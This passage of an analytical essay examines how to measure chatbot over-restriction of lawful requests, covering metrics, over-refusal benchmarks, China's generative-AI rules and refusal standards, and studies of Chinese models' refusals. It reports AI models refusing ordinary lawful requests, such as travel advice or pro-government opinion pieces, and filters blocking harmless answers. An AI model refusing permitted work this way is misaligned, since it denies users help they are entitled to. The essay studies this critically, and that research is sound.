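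Some answers need codes other than "refused" and "fulfilled". Google's Gemma 4 refused 0.2 percent of the translations in the Swiss test but attached warnings about the content to 26.5 percent of them. A warning isn't a restriction if the user still gets the full translation, although a court may not want comments on the evidence added to its translations. A garbled answer from a weak model isn't a restriction either, but it doesn't help the user. For requests for unlawful content, coders should count a request as fulfilled only when the answer contains what the user asked for, since a model can fail to produce anything usable without refusing.

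### The two rates

The over-compliance rate is P(restricted | lawful), the probability that the model restricts a lawful request. Researchers estimate it by dividing the number of lawful prompts the model restricts by the total number of lawful prompts. The miss rate is P(fulfilled | unlawful), the share of unlawful prompts that the model fulfils. Neither rate shows why the model restricts or fulfils a request.

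A test of 1,000 prompts might produce these results:

| Lawyers' label | Prompts | Restricted | Fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful | 800 | 200 | 600 |
| Unlawful | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Disputed | 100 | 60 | 40 |

On the clear cases, the over-compliance rate is 200/800, or 25 percent, and the miss rate is 10/100, or 10 percent.

Because the lawfulness of some prompts is disputed, each rate is a range. The over-compliance rate is lowest if the 60 disputed prompts that the model restricted were all unlawful and the 40 that it fulfilled were all lawful. In that case, the model restricted 200 of 840 lawful prompts, or 23.8 percent. In the opposite case, it restricted 260 of 860, or 30.2 percent. Both extremes are unlikely, and the lower one would require the model to have responded correctly to every prompt on which the lawyers disagreed.

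The miss rate is much less certain. It could be as low as 10/160, about 6 percent, or as high as 50/140, about 36 percent, because the example has 100 disputed prompts and only 100 clearly unlawful ones. A useful estimate of the miss rate needs more unlawful prompts than this.

People often confuse the over-compliance rate with P(lawful | restricted), the share of restrictions that fall on lawful requests. In the example, the model restricted 350 requests, of which between 200 and 260 (57 to 74 percent) were lawful. Most of the restricted requests were therefore lawful, but the model restricted no more than about 30 percent of all lawful requests.

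The lawful share also depends heavily on the mix of prompts, so a researcher could produce almost any lawful share by changing the proportion of lawful prompts in the test. If the same model were given 100 lawful and 800 unlawful prompts and behaved as it did on the clear cases, it would restrict 25 of the lawful prompts and 720 of the unlawful ones. Its over-compliance rate would still be 25 percent and its miss rate 10 percent, but the lawful share of its restrictions would fall from 69 percent on the clear cases to 3 percent.

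Sampling error adds to the legal uncertainty. A rate of 25 percent measured on 800 prompts has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 22 to 28 percent, and a rate of 10 percent measured on 100 prompts has an interval of about 6 to 17 percent. These intervals assume that the prompts are a random sample of some wider group of requests, but prompts written by a researcher usually are not.

### What lawyers found in deleted comments

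The closest precedent for such a test comes from social media. *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), a report by The Future of Free Speech, covered 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels belonging to media outlets, politicians and parties in France, Germany and Sweden, with 20 from each country. For two weeks in the summer of 2023, researchers saved new comments every eight to ten minutes and recorded which ones later disappeared. Of 1,276,731 comments, 43,497 (3.4 percent) disappeared.

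Experts in each country's law then judged the legality of 1,000 deleted comments per platform in France and Germany, and all 1,624 in Sweden. Between 87.5 and 99.7 percent of the deleted comments were lawful, depending on the sample. Coders classed more than half of every sample as ordinary expressions of opinion, rather than insults, hate speech or spam.

Those percentages are P(lawful | deleted). They correspond to the lawful share of restrictions, not to the over-compliance rate. The experts never labelled the comments that stayed online, so the study doesn't directly measure how often lawful comments disappeared. Its deletion counts do allow a rough estimate, on the assumption that all the surviving comments were lawful:

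| Sample | Lawful share of deleted comments | Deleted share of lawful comments (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| German Facebook | 99.7% | 0.6% |
| German YouTube | 98.9% | 11.3% |
| Swedish Facebook | 94.6% | 0.4% |
| Swedish YouTube | 94.6% | 3.9% |
| French Facebook | 92.1% | 1.1% |
| French YouTube | 87.5% | 6.4% |

German Facebook has the highest figure in the first column because almost every comment that disappeared there was lawful. Its figure in the second column is nearly the lowest because only about one lawful comment in 170 disappeared. In the two Swedish samples, the same share of the comments that disappeared was lawful, but lawful comments disappeared almost nine times as often in the YouTube sample. The estimates assume that every surviving comment was lawful, but they don't depend much on this. If a tenth of the surviving comments on German YouTube were unlawful, the estimate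 there would rise only from 11.3 to 12.4 percent.

The Future of Free Speech's data can't support its suggestion that removing too much lawful content may be a bigger problem than removing too little unlawful content, because the data don't include a count of the unlawful comments that remained. About 250 of the deleted comments on German YouTube were unlawful. If just 1 percent of the surviving comments were also unlawful, there would be nearly 1,800 more, and the miss rate, meaning the share of unlawful comments that were not removed, would be 88 percent.

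The researchers also couldn't tell whether the platform, the page's administrator or the commenter had deleted a comment. Not every deletion of a lawful comment suggests excessive caution, since spam made up 29.5 percent of the deleted comments on Swedish Facebook. The experts also judged each reply without seeing the comment it answered. Still, these were real comments from large, politically important pages, and no test of chatbots has a comparable sample of real user requests.

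### Why over-refusal benchmarks measure something else

AI researchers already have tests for needless refusals. The best known, XSTest, has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe prompts. OR-Bench, a successor, has 80,000 benign prompts that seem toxic and 600 toxic ones. Both measure how often a model refuses harmless prompts and how often it answers harmful ones. A test that compares a model's behaviour with the law should likewise measure both kinds of error. Across 25 models, OR-Bench found a correlation of 0.878 between rejecting toxic prompts and rejecting benign ones, which suggests that many models avoided answering toxic prompts by refusing more benign ones.

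But these benchmarks classify prompts by harm, not by legality. A flyer against the King of Thailand may harm nobody and still break Thai law. More often, content is nasty but lawful. *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* reports that under 1 percent of the abusive or insulting comments in one German dataset were punishable under the EU's incitement rules. A benchmark that counts refusing such comments as correct would reward models for restricting speech that those rules almost entirely permit.

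Many safety labels rely on definitions that aren't taken from any country's law. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compares several of these definitions. Meta's filter model, Llama Guard 3, defines hate speech as demeaning or dehumanising people because of characteristics such as race, religion or disability. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, accepts answers that demean people for their profession or political affiliation. German insult law protects a person's honour whatever the insult is about, so AILuminate could accept an answer that is a crime in Germany, and Llama Guard 3 could flag one that is lawful there.

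Benchmarks can even mislabel whether a request is harmless. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that a safety benchmark partly drawn from XSTest treated refusal as the better answer to a request for help drafting a legal notice to a neighbour about a shared fence.

XSTest is also now too easy to show differences between current models. Wuhrmann and colleagues call it largely solved, and AIMS's *XSTest*, an entry in a Stanford catalogue of AI tests, marks it as saturated. A model could get every item right and still refuse all lawful requests for political satire, because answering questions about "killing" a computer process has little to do with distinguishing lawful satire from defamation.

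Several test sets from 2025 and 2026 use one country's law or courts, but none of the following combines lawyers' labels, both lawful and unlawful requests, and a count of refusals. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) comes closest for unlawful requests. The researchers used Chinese and US court judgments to create 5,747 requests for help with crimes or with evading responsibility for them, and legal experts designed the categories of criminal intent. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave unlawful help in about 43 percent of cases under each country's law.

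That is close to a miss rate, although the labels describe the user's crime, not whether the answer itself would be illegal. The set contains no lawful requests, so it can't show whether a cautious model can tell them from unlawful ones. A small Llama model avoided helping in 83 percent of the Chinese cases and 85 percent of the US ones, but it almost never warned users or named the legal problem. It might have recognised the crimes, or it might refuse anything that looks suspicious.

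Every refusal in the Swiss benchmark restricts a lawful task, because a court is free to translate and summarise its own published rulings. Of five models, three refused no summaries, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS had the highest refusal rate, at 14.7 percent. If deflections were rare, these figures amount to over-compliance rates for this one unusual workload.

Gnadt and colleagues used 3,263 German tweets, about 13 percent of them criminal and the rest lawful under a six-question scheme derived from the statutes on insult and defamation. The data tests whether a model can recognise an offence in a finished post, but not whether the model would write the post on request. A researcher could turn each tweet into a request for a similar post and count the requests a chatbot refuses. German lawyers would have to judge the new requests afresh, because a tweet about a real person and a chatbot's draft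 about an invented one may not have the same legal status.

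## How Chinese content rules become refusal targets

Chinese developers test how often a chatbot refuses questions it must refuse and how often it refuses questions it must answer. The test grew out of a few broad prohibitions that government agencies wrote into a 2023 regulation. Developers write the questions themselves, and officials decide in private whether the finished model is good enough.

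### What the Interim Measures prohibit

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. Seven central government agencies issued them, including the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a university or company that builds a model without offering it to the public there is exempt.

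Article 4 requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values". It bans content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security and interests, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. It also bans "fake and harmful information" and the promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity. Four other clauses cover discrimination, intellectual property and business ethics, other people's rights, and accuracy.

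Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content, like a publisher rather than a message board. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model and report it to the authorities (Article 14). No article expressly requires a provider to answer a lawful question.

Article 17 requires services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to complete a security assessment and file with the regulator. An earlier draft would have required the assessment from every provider serving the public (Library of Congress, 2023). The narrower wording may make little difference for chatbots. In *AI in Chains*, Qi expected officials to read it broadly enough to cover any provider serving the public. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed in 2024 described much the same practice, and some people in the industry said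 it extended to products meant only for business customers.

The Measures set no fines of their own. Article 21 refers violations to existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, and crimes to the criminal courts. If no existing law covers a violation, regulators can issue warnings, criticise the company publicly or order corrections. They can also suspend the service if the company refuses to make corrections or the case is serious.

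Chinese courts give developers little help in working out what remains lawful. Ge Chen, who wrote the China chapter in the report by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, says that the authorities interpret vague terms broadly and that no Chinese judgment has ever cited or interpreted the constitutional right to free speech. A company therefore has no free-speech case law to consult when deciding whether helping with a petition "undermines social stability".

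### From one prohibition to a set of numbers

In February 2024 a committee of the Standardization Administration of China released TC260-003, a technical document that turned Article 4 into a list of 31 "safety risks" with tests for them. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025, keeps the list and most of the tests. The figures below come from the final standard, as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Several companies that have to pass the tests, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

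The 31 risks fall into five groups that follow the five clauses of Article 4. The eight risks in the first group repeat the political prohibitions almost word for word. Harm to the national image appears in both texts, so the standard doesn't widen the ban on that point. The second group covers nine kinds of discrimination. The remaining 14 risks concern commercial violations, other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

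A developer that found Article 4 vague will find the list just as vague, but the list comes with quantities. Take the ban on undermining social stability, which is the one most likely to affect a request for help with a petition. The standard puts it in a single item with separatism and national unity, and sets these minimums:

| What the developer prepares | For this one risk | In total |
|---|---|---|
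| Keywords | 200 | 10,000 |
| Questions to test whether the model's answers are acceptable | 50 | 2,000 |
| Questions the model must refuse | 20 | 500 |

The standard supplies none of these keywords or questions, and it leaves the developer to write the procedures and criteria for recognising each risk in an answer. An employee who has to write 20 must-refuse questions about separatism and social stability decides whether to include "help me organise a petition". If the employee includes it, engineers will train the model to refuse it, although neither the regulation nor the standard mentions petitions.

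The totals also push developers beyond the minimum for each risk. The keyword list has to cover the 17 political and discrimination risks, but their minimums add up to only 2,500 words, so the developer must come up with the other 7,500 itself. It also has to update the questions at least monthly. Bit Wise's guide to the 2024 draft, *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, says the monthly updates are meant to keep up with changing censorship directives.

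### The two refusal tests

For the first test, the tester draws at least 300 questions from the bank of questions that the model must refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95 percent of them. In the second test, the model may refuse at most 5 percent of the questions that it should answer. The Standardization Administration of China's Chinese text gives the same two figures, as did TC260-003.

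The first test limits something like the miss rate used in measuring over-compliance, and the second limits something like the over-compliance rate. These matches are approximate because no lawyer has to label the questions as lawful or unlawful.

The figures were requirements in the main text of TC260-003. The draft national standard of May 2024, which CSET also translated, moved them to an appendix marked "for reference", and they remain there with the same values in the final standard. The main text of the final standard keeps the general duty to answer acceptable questions but sets no figure for it.

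A third threshold is that at least 90 percent of the answers sampled from the 2,000-question bank must be free of all 31 risks. The 2024 draft put this figure in the reference appendix too, but the final standard restored it to the main text, so the limit on harmful answers now has a firmer legal footing than the limit on refusals.

Refusing also helps a model pass this third test. A refusal contains no subversion or discrimination, so it counts as acceptable for an ordinary chatbot. A developer that is unsure about a question can therefore raise its score on the 90 percent test by having the model refuse. The refusal lowers its score elsewhere only if the question is in the bank of questions the model should answer, and the developer chooses those questions.

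### What the cap limits and what it leaves open

The bank of questions that a model should answer must contain at least 500 questions, with at least 20 on each of 13 subjects. Nine concern China: its system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs. The other four are gender, age, occupation and health.

The cap does prevent a general chatbot from passing if it refuses every question about China. If a developer wrote 20 questions on each of the nine Chinese subjects and its model refused all of them, the model would refuse 36 percent of a 500-question bank and fail by a wide margin.

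A model can pass the test with a narrower blanket refusal, such as refusing every question about China's political system. If 20 of the 500 questions concern that topic and the model refuses those 20 and no others, a random sample of 300 would contain about 12 of them, a refusal rate of 4 percent. The model would pass about 19 times out of 20.

Developers also control how hard the questions are. A question about how many deputies sit in the national legislature counts towards the minimum for China's system just as much as one about why the legislature almost never rejects a bill. The test consists of single questions, and developers don't have to include requests to draft, translate or organise something, such as a petition.

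The standard doesn't define refusal, so a developer might count a change of subject as a refusal when the model should refuse and as an answer when it should answer. The standard also caps the *model's* refusal rate and defines model-generated content as raw output before any further processing. On a literal reading, the cap doesn't count a lawful question that a keyword filter blocks before it reaches the model, even though the standard separately requires developers to screen what users type.

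For specialised models, the standard requires some refusals of lawful questions. The developer of a tax assistant, for example, may leave Chinese history out of the bank of questions to answer, but must then include it among the questions to refuse. If the assistant declines to say when the Tang dynasty ended, it is doing what the standard requires, although the Interim Measures do not require that refusal. A study that used only the Interim Measures as its legal baseline would count the refusal as over-compliance.

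The final standard requires both refusal banks to cover every language the service supports, which the 2024 draft didn't. But it sets no minimum for each language, so a bank with 490 Chinese questions and 10 English ones could satisfy this requirement.

### Filing and official testing

A company that wants to launch a public chatbot files its model with the authorities. According to Bit Wise, the filing includes a self-assessment report, the service agreement, the rules for labelling training data, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. The Guangzhou Municipal Government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, explains that the provincial internet office forwards the filing to the national regulator. A company that builds a product on someone else's filed model only has to register. Refusals trained into one filed model can therefore end up in many products whose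 makers did not choose them.

Officials receive the keyword list and the questions, so they can tell if either looks inadequate, but the lawful answers that users will lose are harder for them to see. A developer preparing a filing therefore has a reason to lengthen the list, and the only reason the standard gives to shorten it is the 5 percent cap.

When a company carried out its own assessment, TC260-003 also required at least three responsible people to sign the report: the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of its legal part. (The legal representative could sign in two capacities.) The national standard has no such clause. While the rule applied, an executive who approved a permissive model signed for the risk personally, and managers may be more cautious about personal risk than about the company's money.

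The regulator then runs its own tests. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a July 2024 *Financial Times* report that the CAC had forced ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI to take part in a review of their models. Moonshot's model Kimi withheld help with a petition in Chinese cities. Officials could have raised such requests with Moonshot during the review, but the report doesn't show that they did.

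An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said the tests took months of trial and error, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, which summarises the same report. One of the lawyers interviewed by Bit Wise said it isn't really possible to fail, since a company that doesn't pass adjusts its model and tries again. But trying again takes time, and delay can hurt a company whose competitors release new models every few months. Having to guess which answers displeased the officials would lengthen the delay, and the quickest fix would then be to make the model refuse more.

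The CAC had accepted 190 models by August 2024, but it publishes only the successful filings. The news outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45 percent of China's 305 models had registered. The others had not necessarily failed, because academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to offer them to the public.

### Margins above the pass marks

The standard is nominally voluntary, but few companies would ignore it, because they must show the regulator how they comply with the Interim Measures and the standard describes how to do that. According to Bit Wise, meeting the standard is necessary but not sufficient for approval.

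NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells content-compliance services, advised clients to exceed the standard. According to Bit Wise, NetEase said that provincial offices of the CAC often demand higher scores than the standard requires. It recommended a refusal rate of at least 97 percent on questions that a model must refuse, where the standard requires 95 percent, and a test bank of at least 5,000 to 10,000 questions, where the standard requires 2,000. NetEase gave this advice while the standard was still a draft, but the final version kept the draft's figures.

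This looks like a clear case of over-compliance, but I would be slow to count it as one.

The 97 percent applies to questions that the model must refuse anyway, so refusing more of them doesn't deny users any lawful answers. The extra refusals become over-compliance only if the developer put lawful questions in that bank, or if training the model to refuse more of the questions it must refuse also makes it refuse more lawful ones. The second effect is plausible because the two kinds of refusal were closely correlated in OR-Bench.

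Aiming above the pass mark also protects against an unlucky sample. A model that refuses exactly 95 percent of the questions it must refuse will refuse fewer than 285 in a random sample of 300 about 43 percent of the time. At 97 percent, the risk of failing drops to about 2 percent. A company that expected officials to draw their own sample would want those two extra points even if every province applied the published pass mark exactly.

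Whether the margin goes beyond the law depends on who asked for it. If a provincial office insists on 97 percent, the company is complying with an informal demand, but if the office would have accepted 95, the margin is the company's own caution. NetEase is well informed, since one of its subsidiaries helped draft the final standard, but it also has a commercial reason to describe regulators as strict. To settle the question, researchers would need the scores that companies submitted in each province and the offices' responses, neither of which is public.

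The NetEase figures are therefore decent evidence that officials ask for more than the published rules require, but they only weakly support the claim that developers restrict more than officials ask. Developers are more likely to be overcautious in choosing questions and keywords, where nobody sets an upper limit.

Companies may prefer to restrict outputs rather than training data. In an April 2024 article quoted by Bit Wise, Alibaba asked regulators to be more relaxed about training data and suggested placing more restrictions on outputs instead. Filtering data is costly, and Qi argues that it makes models worse by narrowing what they learn from. A refusal affects only the user who asked the question, so a developer that has to satisfy the regulator probably loses less by refusing.

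### Enforcement after launch

Regulators stay in touch with developers once a chatbot is public, much as they do with social media companies, according to Bit Wise's sources. They also run campaigns such as "Clear and Bright", which targeted the misuse of AI from April to July 2025. *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* (Woo, 2025), a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the authorities said they had removed 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful AI-generated content during three months of an enforcement campaign.

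That number is weak evidence of the risk a developer takes with a single answer. It counts pieces of content, not penalties against developers, and it doesn't separate political text from fake videos, fraud or pornography. It also doesn't show how much of the content came from chatbots that had passed the official tests.

New labeling rules may matter more. Woo reports that AI-generated text, images and videos must now carry labels and be traceable, which makes it easier to find and punish people who spread unwanted content. Officials could also use the label to trace a chatbot's answer, once a user posts it, to the service that generated it. That raises the chance of enforcement for answers that people are likely to share, such as slogans, satire and open letters, but leaves it low for most others.

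Users face sanctions as well. Under TC260-003, providers were to take measures such as suspending service when someone entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. The national standard lets providers choose the thresholds but requires them to announce the rule. Article 14 of the Interim Measures also requires providers to report users they find using the service for illegal activities. Qi expected such rules to scare some people away from Chinese chatbots. If that happened, refusal rates would miss part of the chilling effect, because those people would never ask their questions.

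### The case that regulators have been lenient

Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar then at the University of Hong Kong, read the same regulation as a sign of support for the industry. In *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand*, Zhang (2023) noted that the final Interim Measures were much softer than the draft, which would have required training data and outputs to be "true and accurate" and given companies three months to fix a model that produced banned content. Two weeks after the final version took effect, the CAC allowed eight companies to launch chatbots. Zhang expected regulators and courts to be lenient with AI companies, as they had been with early consumer internet companies.

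Later events partly support this. The national standard dropped TC260-003's rule that providers use only foundation models filed with the regulator, and a clause about guiding models towards "positive" content. In August 2024 the head of the CAC promised to make filing easier and cheaper. Developers still run the standard's tests themselves, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing, cited by Bit Wise, argued that companies could hide non-compliant training data. The introduction to CSET's translation of the Standardization Administration of China's standard also expresses doubt that officials can enforce its stricter measures in such a competitive industry. Woo's sources said that the authorities don't want to regulate so much that China falls behind the United States.

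But Zhang wrote in October 2023, before TC260-003 and before lawyers described repeated rounds of official testing. Zhang's prediction also concerned legal infringements by AI companies in general, which Zhang compared with Western disputes over copyright, privacy and defamation. Officials can be relaxed about these and still be strict about politics. Alibaba's request for looser data rules is consistent with this, since it excluded national security.

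Scholars also disagree about how demanding the filing process is. Zhang, as quoted by Bit Wise, wrote that many companies merely have to register their security assessments. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, described a process closer to licensing, in which officials withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. For public chatbots in 2024, the lawyers' accounts support Sheehan. Zhang's description fits companies that build on a model someone else has filed, so both may be right about different parts of the industry.

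Official attitudes can also change. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes a cycle in which the Communist Party favours growth when it feels technologically weak and tightens ideological control when it feels strong. DeepSeek's success restored the leadership's confidence while the economy remained sluggish, so there are reasons both to tighten control and to favour growth. The published refusal targets were 95 and 5 percent in February 2024 and were unchanged in the standard issued in April 2025. Any change in how strict officials are about what chatbots refuse is more likely to be in the tests they run themselves.

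## What Chinese models and services refuse

Chinese regulators don't publish the scores that developers submit, so outsiders learn what Chinese models refuse by testing the models. Most researchers who have done this counted refusals without checking whether Chinese law required them.

### Refusals on 145 political questions

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four from China and five from the United States. Each question asked the model to introduce a person, event, organisation or law. The subjects came from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. Pan and Xu asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations (fewer for Baidu's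 Ernie Bot) and counted a reply as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot".

When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The US models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time. The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the Interim Measures took effect. The other three Chinese models came out under those rules, yet BaiChuan refused almost twice as often as Ernie Bot.

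Refusals also varied widely by subject. According to the supplement that Pan and Xu published with the article, BaiChuan most often refused questions about democratic movements such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, then questions about Uyghurs and Tibetans, then those about local protests. It rarely refused questions about China's leaders, policies or earlier history.

Thirty of the 145 questions covered less sensitive topics, on which the government allows public discussion or promotes its own account. These topics include Xi Jinping, the law against domestic violence and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Chinese models refused these questions far less often than the full set, and the gap between them and the US models was much smaller. A model that avoided politics in general, or was bad at answering questions about China, would have done poorly on these as well.

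Pan and Xu chose the 30 topics by their own judgement, then checked that Baidu's censored search engine returned information about them. Some choices are debatable. For example, they put the Great Chinese Famine on the less sensitive list but left off the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that led to it.

Pan and Xu also asked the questions in English, except with Ernie Bot. Models refused somewhat more in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and US models, so the language of the question explains only a little of the gap. They say their comparison can't show that regulation caused the rest.

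DeepSeek also gave a completely inaccurate answer about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the US models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. When asked about the dissident Wei Jingsheng, another replied that no official information identified him as a democracy activist and that everyone should obey the law. Pan and Xu treat such answers as a sign of censorship, although a model may also give false answers about a person because its training data contained little about them. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were wrong only about 8 percent of the time, which is within the US range, so the Chinese models weren't all less accurate.

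These figures don't measure over-compliance, because nobody labelled the answers as lawful or unlawful. A neutral summary of the domestic violence law is lawful under any interpretation, so refusing to give one goes beyond what the law requires. But a frank account of the Tiananmen killings might count as harming the nation's image, at least as Chinese officials interpret the phrase, so a model that refuses to give one may be complying with the law. BaiChuan's 60 percent includes both kinds of refusal in unknown proportions.

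In the article's clearest example of excessive refusal, which is anecdotal, DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. They suggest that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong may be the cause.

### The same request in different cities

Liu and colleagues came closer to measuring excess restriction, because every request in their main experiment described lawful and nonviolent activity. The user was always an ordinary citizen with a view on one of 18 policies, such as a pension reform or a minimum wage. Half the requests were for help organising other people, for example through a petition, a boycott or a strike. The rest were for help with solo research and writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece. Half of all requests supported the government's policy and half opposed it.

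Each request came in three versions. For example, the request about pensions was set in Chengdu and Xi'an, in Paris and Toulouse, or in the invented towns of Ashford and Northgate. Only the place names and the words for the government changed, so a model that treated the versions differently was reacting to the place. The full set had 216 political requests.

When prompted in English, the four Chinese models refused 86 percent of requests about China, 24 percent of those about a foreign democracy and 28 percent of those about invented towns. Naming a real place therefore made little difference unless it was in China. Human coders who checked a sample of answers found nearly the same gap, 77 percent against 22 percent.

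The averages conceal large differences between companies:

| Model | Refused, China | Refused, foreign democracy | Change in refusals when the user wants to organise others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 98.6% | 61.1% | +49 points |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | −2 points |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 84.7% | 11.1% | +19 points |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 70.8% | 12.5% | +42 points |

Doubao accounts for most of the refusals about foreign democracies. The other three models refused only 11 to 13 percent of those requests.

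Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether the models follow a pattern that political scientists had found on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. The models followed it partly:

| | Writing alone | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting the government | 24% | 54% |
| Opposing the government | 42% | 66% |

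Whether a request involved organising people affected refusals more than whether it supported or criticised the government. The models refused 54 percent of requests to organise people in support of the government, and 42 percent of requests to criticise it without organising anyone. DeepSeek was an exception and refused both kinds of request about equally often. Organising raised refusals by 27 percentage points for political activity and by 8 points for non-political events such as a charity book drive, but with only four models the difference could be due to chance.

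The percentages in this second table average over all three settings, so two-thirds of the requests were not about China. The refusal rates for requests about China must be much higher. The models refused 86 percent of the Chinese versions overall, and the four cells contain equal numbers of requests. Even if the models had refused every request in three of the cells, they would have had to refuse 44 percent in the fourth to reach that average. So when a user wanted to write alone in support of a Chinese government policy, the models refused at least 44 percent of the time.

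That is hard to reconcile with any reading of the Interim Measures. An official might regard a strike or a sit-in in Wuhan as a threat to social stability, even if the prompt describes it as lawful, but would find it much harder to see one citizen's article supporting the government's pension plan that way. The requests to write alone are therefore better evidence of over-compliance than the requests about organising, even though the models refused them less often.

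A model might refuse too much because it can't distinguish criticism from organising. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving the four Chinese models the same requests in Chinese and asking them only to classify each one. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly classified 95 percent of the requests that involved no organising. But when asked in English to carry out requests they had classified as involving no organising, DeepSeek refused 35 percent, Qwen 18 percent and Kimi 8 percent.

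Doubao refused to classify requests 62 times out of 432, and 61 of those refusals concerned political organising in China. These refusals do not show whether Doubao recognises the distinction.

For the other three models, the result weakens the idea that developers refuse whole topics because they can't sort requests precisely enough. These models could sort requests by whether they involved organising, but may still be unable to sort them by whether an official would object, which is what the developer needs to know.

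When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap in outright refusals between China and foreign democracies fell from 62 points to 18, partly because the models deflected far more often in Chinese than in English. Counting deflections as restrictions raises the gap to 32 points. Many deflections gave part of the requested help, though, so the gap in what users lost is probably between 18 and 32 points.

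Even the larger figure is about half the English one. A smaller gap could mean that the models helped more with requests about China or less with requests about other countries, and the two would affect users very differently. The effect of organising hardly changed between languages. Since most people in China write to chatbots in Chinese, the contrast between 86 and 24 percent is a poor guide to their experience.

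In a separate comparison, Liu and colleagues gave the models 58 harmful political requests, on matters such as rigging elections or planning a coup, and 58 harmful requests that weren't political. The Chinese models refused 89 percent of the political requests and the US models 65 percent. For the other requests, the rates were 100 and 94 percent. These rates are weak evidence that Chinese models are especially cautious about politics. When the researchers tried all 70 ways of dividing the eight models into two groups of four, about a quarter of the divisions produced a difference at least as large (p = 0.243).

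The apparent difference came mostly from two permissive US models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-4o, and disappeared without them. Gemini refused only 21 percent of the political requests, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused almost 90 percent, about as many as the Chinese models. This doesn't contradict Pan and Xu, who asked for information about China, whereas developers in any country may want their models to refuse to help plan a coup.

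In the main experiment, US models were also more likely to refuse requests about China. They refused 23 percent of the requests set in Chinese cities and none of those set in foreign democracies. The difference was much larger for Chinese models.

### Filters that react to words

Pan and Xu sent their questions through programming interfaces, as did Liu and colleagues. People who use the companies' websites also encounter the filters installed there. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) studied five of these websites in March 2025. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 questions likely to trigger blocking. They prepared each question in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and asked each of the 240 versions five times.

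Filters acted at three stages. An input filter checks the question before the model starts to answer. A search filter can stop the process during or after the web search. An output filter checks the answer as the model writes it, so a user may see several sentences appear before an error message replaces them. All five services blocked content at the input and output stages, and Baidu, DeepSeek and Kimi also blocked it after a search.

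| Service | Versions blocked at least once, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Baidu | 186 (78%) |
| Kimi | 117 (49%) |
| DeepSeek | 88 (37%) |
| Qwen | 62 (26%) |
| Doubao | 14 (6%) |

The experts chose questions that were likely to cause trouble, so these percentages don't measure how often filters interrupt ordinary users. They also don't measure how restrictive a service is as a whole. Doubao's filters blocked the fewest questions here, but Doubao refused nearly every request about China in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. The requests and model versions differed, but a company whose model already refuses has less need for a filter.

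If the input filter on DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question once, it blocked it all five times. Output filters were much less consistent. In 349 cases a service blocked the output at least once, but it did so every time in only 29 of them.

The likely reason is that the question stays the same while the model words its answer differently each time. If half of a model's answers to a question contain a phrase on the filter's list, the chance that the service blocks all five answers is only about 3 percent. A researcher measuring over-compliance who asks such a question only once has an even chance of recording it as permitted.

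Some of the blocked questions were harmless. When asked in English who the leader of China is, Qwen wrote a short answer naming Xi Jinping as president, but the service then replaced it with a warning about inappropriate content. DeepSeek's filter blocked its answers to the same question in at least four out of five attempts in every language. Baidu's filter repeatedly removed answers about the sources of tension between the United States and China, which tend to mention territorial disputes in the South China Sea.

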